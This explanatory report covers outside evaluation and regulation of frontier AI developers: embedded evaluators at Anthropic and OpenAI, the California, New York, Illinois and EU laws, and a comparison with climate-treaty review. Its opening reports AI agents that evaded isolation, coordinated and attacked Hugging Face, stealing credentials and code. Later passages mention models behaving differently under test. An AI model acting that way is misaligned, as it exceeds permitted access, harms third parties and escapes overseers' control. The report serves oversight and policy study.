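Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. OpenAI had meant to keep roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in the attack. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI called the incident a potential loss-of-control "warning shot", and California later cited it in a lawsuit against the company.

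OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

There was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of them, said the agents' summaries were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or missed key details. He also said the field lacks good ways to oversee many AI agents working together. The published findings still come from outsiders who saw internal evidence, and they are much better than having only OpenAI's account. But a claim that nothing else important happened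 deserves less weight than a specific event the investigators confirmed.

The investigation covered one incident and did not give the three researchers a mandate to judge OpenAI's framework, but it strengthened the case for admitting evaluators earlier and for longer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's internal controls, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to that of employees.

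### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge. Both companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories agreed to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That is a weaker promise than employee-level access, because a company could work with an evaluator and still show it very little.

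The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA). One source told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. On 14 October, METR called for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

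Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, has less access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A tier between the two gives evaluators more information than SecureBio gets and lets them publish without approval.

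OpenAI announced pilots with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, whose role is the closest equivalent to METR's at Anthropic, describes its pilot in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
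| Team and time | Six people, already at work by 15 October | Six people for four months |
| Staff contact | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
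| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR may challenge in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| Power to judge the framework | Probably, as part of the company's practices | Not part of the assignment |

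Much depends on how Anthropic applies its redaction categories. The November study of research speed was published with most of its key evidence removed, under an older agreement that let Anthropic redact anything non-public. McCandlish described that study as separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The new terms are stricter as written, but they won't really be tested until there is a report that Anthropic would rather not see published in full.

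At OpenAI, the restriction on publishing what employees say may be just as important. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but the public will not learn what the engineer said.

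Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the other three pilots at OpenAI. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

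Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for alignment after training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. This work resembles technical assistance more than a review of whether OpenAI is safe.

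None of the four has a remit to judge OpenAI's safety framework as a whole. Transluce comes closest because it assesses OpenAI's tests, and poor tests could make a framework inadequate even if the company followed it. But Transluce could find the tests excellent without considering whether OpenAI's thresholds are too high. Apollo and METR will check claims about how models behave and whether safeguards detect misconduct. Zvi points out that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments either.

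### The dispute over OpenAI's pledge

Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the November terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company can often approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they meet.

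OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI has agreed to share training checkpoints, source code and monitoring records, which goes beyond letting assessors test a finished model. This access makes the pilots valuable, but the complaint about Altman's pledge still stands, because an employee could ask a colleague a question without first checking a list.

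Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed joined the criticism. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to Zvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

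The researchers say the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it does not want outsiders to find. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that external auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's public commitment, and says nobody had a good answer. OpenAI says it has to protect confidentiality while it and its assessors work out a new procedure. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, assessors would still need a safe way to hear from employees who disagree with management.

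OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company describing the Accord as an agreement to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Zvi thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the Accord but not Altman's promise, which the announcement did not mention. He still welcomes them and hopes they will lead to fuller access.

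### Payment, choice and independence

METR, the only evaluator in both companies' programmes, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an auditor softens its findings to keep a paying client. AI companies do give METR access and free tokens, the units in which they meter model use. In the study of Anthropic's research speed, METR used the free tokens mostly to analyse data.

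But METR cannot do this work unless companies give it access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them even without a fee. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A company could decline to renew an arrangement after a harsh report. METR did say that Anthropic's public report understated the speed-up, which is some evidence that it does not hold back criticism, but a single case cannot show what it would do if its access were at risk.

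Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which limit how soon people may move between a company and its assessor. Such rules matter because a reviewer that might sell itself to the company under review would have an obvious reason to please it. According to The Information's reporting, as relayed by Zvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

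The field is also small, and few people have the necessary skills, so some overlap is hard to avoid. METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks, and its staff helped write both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the paper on compliance reviews. Staff of Apollo Research and Transluce also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. But an organisation that helped design frameworks may find it harder than a newcomer to conclude that the whole approach is inadequate.

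A review team needs enough people as well as expertise. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports, leaving some problems unexamined. He still prefers the arrangement to none, and suggests that Anthropic add evaluators as its models become more capable.

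Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell objects that bank examiners work in larger teams and follow procedures established over decades. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish its opinion. Unless a statute requires an audit, a developer that dislikes a reviewer can look for another or go without.

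Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They also propose a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of US public companies. A government would give final approval to its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke the accreditation of an auditor that did poor work.

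## What legislation lets regulators and auditors judge

Unlike a voluntary agreement between a developer and its reviewer, a law can make outside review compulsory and penalise a bad result. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that lead the largest developers to write safety frameworks. In the three American states, officials can penalise a developer for failing to publish or follow a framework, but nobody has a clear power to reject a framework for being too weak. European officials have more room to do so, because EU law also requires developers to reduce the risks.

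### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

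The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The developer therefore has to explain how it sets its thresholds, but the act does not set any or state how much risk is acceptable. The list mentions adequacy only once, in requiring the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards before deploying a model.

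Alder, the invented developer whose framework covers only cyberattacks, would probably be in breach. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons, so the state's Attorney General could argue that Alder's framework is incomplete. But Alder could fix this by adding a page on biology with a threshold as absurdly high as its cyber threshold, and the Attorney General would then have no obvious grounds to object.

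An ambitious Attorney General might still try to challenge a framework as inadequate. The act penalises a failure to publish "a compliant document" and defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". On a generous reading, a document whose safeguards could not mitigate anything is not a framework. This argument might succeed against an almost empty document, but it would be much harder to win against a mediocre one because the act does not specify how much mitigation is enough. The legislature also wrote that its intent was "to create more transparency". It stated in the findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care, but did not make due care a duty.

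The ban on false statements is a more promising way to judge a framework's content. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Suppose Alder claims that its word filter makes a major cyberattack very unlikely. To prove the claim false, the Attorney General would have to show what the filter can and cannot stop, so the court would examine how well the filter works. Alder would have a defence if it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It could also avoid this scrutiny by making no claim about the level of risk.

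Developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official decides whether the justification is good enough. A change as large as Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite would surely count as material.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The state's Office of Emergency Services reviews reports of serious incidents and receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use of models, but the act gives it no role in reviewing frameworks.

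The whistleblower provisions are broader than the penalties. They protect employees who work on these risks and have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company has broken no rule. An engineer at Alder could therefore tell the Attorney General that the framework is dangerously weak. The Attorney General could look for false statements or a breach of another law, but could not use SB 53 to penalise the weakness itself.

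### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first passed in 2025, would have gone further. It required developers to put a written safety protocol in place before deploying a model. It also barred deployment when there was an unreasonable catastrophic risk, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. A developer could have followed its own protocol and still broken that rule, so enforcers would have had to judge whether the protocol was good enough.

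The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaces the original text with one that largely follows California's SB 53, including the same ten matters and the same definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It penalizes developers for the same four failures as California's law: not publishing or sending a required document, making a false statement, not reporting an incident, and not complying with their own framework. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

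New York's law gives officials more power than California's in some ways. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter, so a vague paragraph that might pass in California could fail in New York, though a detailed description of a poor safeguard could still meet this requirement. A developer that wants to report on its internal use of models less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it can specify another reasonable schedule itself.

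New York also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which they must renew at least every two years. The statement must include the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the office can ask for more information. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act does not make the quality of a framework a condition of filing, so Alder could file an acceptable statement.

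How much the office can do will depend on its rules. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad and expects that the department may seek a leading role in AI like the one it already has in cybersecurity. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and may consider new reporting duties, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office could plausibly define how much detail is enough, for instance by requiring each developer to state which test results would trigger a threshold. It is doubtful that the office could also set the threshold itself, because its rules have to implement an act that sets no minimum level of safety.

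State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill in May 2026 that would remove this doubt. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consider industry practice, international standards and other jurisdictions' laws, and consult developers, academics and civil society. It would also have to review its rules every year.

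Under this bill, a regulator could tell Alder that its cyber threshold is too high, even if Alder had never missed a test. The bill does not define an unreasonable level of risk, so the office would still have to decide how much safety to demand. But a public authority would make that decision, after consultation, rather than each company.

### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham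 & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. A handout by the technology supplier Carahsoft describes the auditor's task as checking whether the developer complies with its own framework. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be made public within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the report. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and again only the Attorney General can seek them.

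DLA Piper (2026) adds that the act includes provisions to ensure that the auditor has appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials. The auditor must follow the developer's security protocols and confidentiality requirements. The act improves on the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI because an Illinois developer that falls out with its auditor will still have to find another.

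People will probably trust the audits more than they should as evidence of safety. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls them "independent third-party safety audits of frontier AI models", but Latham & Watkins' term, "annual compliance audit", is more exact. Cooley (2026) interprets the law as part of a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that those processes are "actually operating as intended". But each developer decides what its processes are intended to do, so Alder could still get a cleaner report than Birch, even though Birch is the more careful of the two invented developers.

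Compulsory audits also give developers a reason to keep their commitments vague, because an auditor can find a breach of a promise to test monthly much more easily than a breach of a promise to test "as appropriate". But an auditor who cannot verify a vague commitment may say so in a public report, and the developer might prefer to write a clearer commitment than to explain every year why nobody can check it.

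### Verifiers and auditors in California

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate the people who assess AI systems but do not require developers to hire them.

SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency, a state agency, until 1 January 2028 to set out how an auditor can apply for designation. Applicants may be companies, nonprofits, academic institutions or individuals. They must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency then decides whether to designate them.

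The verifiers themselves will therefore set much of the standard of judgement. However, the agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a verifier's designation that cover conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

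A designated verifier could in principle judge whether a framework is adequate, since the agency will have recognised its expertise in assessing risk as well as in checking records. But the act states that it does not require anyone to hire a verifier or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California, and it does not create liability solely for failing to meet a standard. Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, governance and funding, but is not required to include what it found at any developer.

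The only legal effect on developers is in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The wording refers only to whether the audit was performed, though a court would presumably also want to know what the auditor found. A developer could therefore use a careful audit as some evidence that it had acted responsibly.

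Early drafts would have given private bodies much more power. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the Attorney General would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

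That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and so given certifiers some power over the content of safety measures. It would also have made lenient certification more harmful, because a developer could have chosen a lenient certifier and gained protection in court against the people its model had harmed. A later draft replaced certification with audits. The committee analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 813* shows that these audits could have used an "advanced safety standard" instead of checking compliance with state law. The enacted text contains neither the presumption nor the advanced standard.

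AB 1405, the companion law, regulates anyone who audits the controls that a company needs to comply with California law. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so AB 1405 should cover audits of whether they do. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering.

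Registration mostly involves disclosure. An auditor lists its certifications, describes its services in no more than 500 words and submits its operating procedure, including the basis for any claims about how reliable its methods are. The state must say on the registry that it does not endorse the listed auditors. This makes registration a much weaker signal than designation under SB 813, which requires applicants to demonstrate expertise.

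The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor may not review its own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. The rule against reviewing its own work would probably have stopped SaferAI from auditing G42's compliance with the framework SaferAI had helped write, although SaferAI could still publish a grade. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own professional standards instead.

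Under AB 1405, the audit report must state whether the company followed its internal safety protocols, describe the limits of the auditor's access and, where appropriate, suggest how to fix each deficiency. This gives the auditor a little room to comment on the protocols' quality. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it. A developer could commission voluntary audits, keep unfavourable reports private and advertise favourable ones, as long as its public statements were not misleading.

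California's two laws are better understood as preparation for safety assessments, although Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the state was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will already have rules about who can carry them out.

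### The European Union's duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The act presumes that a model can pose such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer that identifies a serious risk and does nothing can therefore break the law even if its own framework allowed this.

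Independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while other companies must use other adequate means to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires each signatory to write a framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework must always address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk the developer identifies, it must define measurable tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do. It must also set risk acceptance criteria, which explain how it decides whether the remaining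 risk is acceptable and include a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk does not meet those criteria, the developer may not simply go ahead.

Alder's framework would fail quickly, because it covers only one of the four risks and gives no justification for its threshold. But the code does not set an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so the developer proposes its own limit and the AI Office has to decide whether the justification is convincing.

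Signatories must also have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The evaluators may discover that a safeguard fails or that a model is more capable than its developer thought, but they do not approve the framework. The code requires developers to assess their own frameworks regularly, considering both whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it.

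The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can act in stages:

1. It can demand documents and other information from a developer.
2. If that is not enough to assess compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. If an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can request that the developer mitigate it. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
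4. It can fine a developer that breaches the act, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, hundreds of times the penalty for a single violation in any of the three American states. The EU's Court of Justice can review a fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

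A developer does not need the AI Office's approval before it adopts a framework, and the framework remains in force if the office does not respond. But the office can examine whether the framework leads the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risk, as Article 55 requires, and can object if it does not. In practice, an objection would probably be a finding that the developer had failed to deal with a particular risk. If the developer had followed its framework, that finding would still be a judgement on the framework's content.

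The office would face two difficulties in such a case. Much of the law depends on words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", so a signatory that had followed the code's procedure would have a respectable defence. The office would also need technical evidence that would hold up in court, about models that may have changed before the case is heard. It does not appear to have publicly found any developer's framework inadequate yet. That is only weak evidence that the frameworks are good, because the office has had enforcement powers for only a few months and can raise concerns with a developer in private.

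### Federal proposals and the future of the state laws

Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organizations, and large frontier developers would have to hire them for audits. This would combine California's public recognition of verifiers with Illinois's compulsory audit. Whether the verifiers could judge adequacy would depend on the standard they had to apply. Virginia's more cautious law directs state officials to study whether such a system is feasible.

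A discussion draft has no legal force, and the White House Accord that leading developers signed in September 2026 is voluntary. Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the California and New York acts could be among them. Under SB 53's own terms, the act does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, officials would lose even the power to penalise a developer for ignoring its own framework.

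### Who may judge compliance and who may judge adequacy

Courts have the last word wherever an official seeks a penalty.

| Law or proposal | Who may judge compliance | Who may judge adequacy | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney General | Nobody directly, though a case about false statements may touch on it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended (from 2027) | Attorney General | Nobody directly, though the new office may be able to demand more detail | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
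| New York, bill of May 2026 (proposed) | Attorney General | The new office, by setting minimum standards | Frameworks would have to meet the standards |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Independent auditor every year; Attorney General | Nobody directly | Public summary of the audit; same maximum penalties as New York |
| California, SB 813 (procedures due by 2028) | Designated verifier, if a developer hires one | Designated verifier, if a developer asks it to | An audit is relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm |
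| California, AB 1405 (from 2029) | Registered auditor, if a developer hires one | Nobody directly, though the auditor may suggest improvements | Report to the developer |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | AI Office, on behalf of the Commission | AI Office, by judging whether the developer has assessed and mitigated systemic risk | Requested measures, including withdrawal of a model; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
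| US, Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Federally licensed verifier | Depends on the standard for the audit | None unless Congress passes it |

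## How climate treaties divided the power to review

Governments have had a similar argument over their own climate targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, they negotiated the targets and set up a committee that could penalise states for missing them. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state sets its own target, and the treaty's reviewers may not judge whether it is high enough. The Paris Agreement resembles California's SB 53 in this respect but has no fines.

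### Negotiated targets under Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. An annex set each country's limit. The European Union had to emit 8% less than in 1990 and Canada 6% less, while Australia could emit 8% more. Developing countries had no limits. Governments set the limits by bargaining, and no expert body had to confirm that they were fair or that together they would prevent dangerous warming.

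Expert review teams checked each country's emissions data every year. If a country had left out a source of emissions or used a poor method, the team could calculate a more cautious estimate. If the country failed to fix a problem with a mandatory requirement, the team listed the problem as a "question of implementation" and the Compliance Committee considered it.

The committee had two branches of ten members each. The facilitative branch gave advice and early warnings. The enforcement branch ruled on whether states had kept within their limits, met the reporting rules and stayed eligible to trade emission allowances. The consequences depended on the breach:

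- A state that exceeded its limit lost 1.3 tonnes of its next period's allowance for every excess tonne. It also had to write a plan for returning to compliance and could no longer sell allowances.
- A state that broke the reporting rules received a public declaration of non-compliance and had to submit a plan for putting things right.
- A state that no longer met the conditions for trading lost access to Kyoto's carbon markets until it did.

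The enforcement branch first ruled against a state in April 2008. Greece had moved its emissions inventory work to a different group of specialists, and reviewers who visited in 2007 doubted that the new arrangement could produce reliable figures. The branch declared Greece in non-compliance, suspended it from the carbon markets and demanded a plan to correct the problem. Greece reorganised its inventory work, and the branch restored its trading rights that November.

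Enforcement worked well against Greece because the rule was clear, and Greece could repair the fault within months and wanted to keep trading. The penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was weaker than it looked, because it applied only if a state accepted another limit. A state that exceeded its limit by 10 million tonnes would then have lost 13 million tonnes from its next allowance. Japan and Russia refused to accept limits for the second period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and left a year later, before the committee could apply the penalty. The United States had never ratified the protocol.

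Even at its strongest, Kyoto's review covered only compliance. The committee could suspend Greece over its emissions accounting, but it had no power to rule that Australia's target, which allowed an 8% increase in emissions, was too generous.

### From negotiated limits to national pledges

In 2009, a conference in Copenhagen failed to produce a treaty that would extend negotiated limits to all the big emitters. Many states announced voluntary pledges instead, and a conference in Cancún gave these a formal place in the UN system a year later. In Cancún, developing countries agreed to more outside checking of their reports, on the condition that it would not cover their choice of policy. A 2013 text of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention under which states negotiated both Kyoto and Paris, repeats this condition by excluding "discussion about the appropriateness" of a developing country's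 domestic policies from the experts' analysis of its report.

States made one serious attempt to have pledges examined while it was still easy to change them. In 2013, they agreed to announce their intended pledges well before the Paris conference. At a conference in Lima the following year, the European Union and small island states pressed for a formal assessment, in which governments would explain their pledges and others could ask them to do more. China and India were among the states that opposed this as an intrusion on national sovereignty. As a compromise, states asked the UNFCCC secretariat only to add up the pledges by November 2015.

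In Paris, governments noted "with concern" that the pledges would together lead to emissions of about 55 billion tonnes in 2030, far above the roughly 40 billion required to limit warming to 2°C. They adopted the agreement anyway and left the pledges as they were.

An advance review might have closed some of that gap, since governments find it harder to raise a target after announcing it at home. It might also have led some to pledge less, or nothing, to avoid a public argument about fairness that governments had no agreed way to settle. A country with a long history of burning coal and a poor country with fast-growing demand for electricity can each give a principled reason why the other should cut more.

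### What a state must promise under Article 4

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement says each state "shall" prepare, communicate and maintain a nationally determined contribution (NDC), with a new one every five years. It says each NDC "will" go further than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". Lawyers disagree about how strictly this second provision binds states, since it uses "will" rather than "shall".

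According to C2ES (2024), a US climate policy institute, an NDC must also describe the state's planning process, assumptions and methods, and explain why the state considers its contribution fair and ambitious. Each government therefore has to write a short defence of its NDC's adequacy, but the treaty gives no body the task of assessing that defence.

### Following the United Kingdom's NDC

In January 2025, the United Kingdom submitted its nationally determined contribution (NDC) for 2035, promising to cut emissions to at least 81% below their 1990 level, up from 68% by 2030. Four processes under the treaty may examine this pledge or what follows from it, but none of them may decide whether 81% is enough.

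The committee created by Article 15 has 12 expert members. It must open a case if a state has not communicated or maintained an NDC, has not submitted a mandatory report, or has not taken part in the required discussion of its progress. Under Decision 20/CMA.1, which governments adopted in 2018, the committee's consideration of such a case "will not address the content" of the NDC. A British NDC promising to cut emissions by 1% would therefore have satisfied the committee as well as one promising 81%.

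If the UK had submitted nothing, the committee could have held a dialogue with it, recommended an action plan or issued a finding of fact. It cannot impose penalties. According to Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026), 45 states had still not submitted a new NDC when the committee met in July 2026, and 12 of them had ignored its repeated attempts to find out why. The committee decided to invite them to its next meeting.

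The technical expert review under Article 13 goes into much more detail. Every two years, the UK reports its emissions and its progress towards its NDC. The secretariat then assembles a team of experts led by two reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The team should send its first questions at least four weeks before the main review week, and the UK should try to answer requests within two weeks. The UK can comment on a draft before the team publishes its report, normally within a year of starting. *Technical Details*, a World Resources Institute guide, explains that this system builds on two earlier ones, which had separate procedures for industrialised and developing countries.

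The team can tell the UK that its estimates of methane emissions do not follow the guidelines. It can also consider how far the UK has implemented and achieved its NDC. But under decision 18/CMA.1 it may not "review the adequacy or appropriateness of a Party's NDC". The Cancún restriction covered only developing countries' policies, but this one covers every state's NDC.

The same paragraph bars the team from reviewing the adequacy of a state's domestic actions or of the indicators it has chosen to measure its progress. These restrictions also weaken compliance review. Suppose that British emissions in 2033 are far above the path to an 81% cut. Until the UK missed the target, the team could record the gap but could not conclude that the government's policies were too weak to close it.

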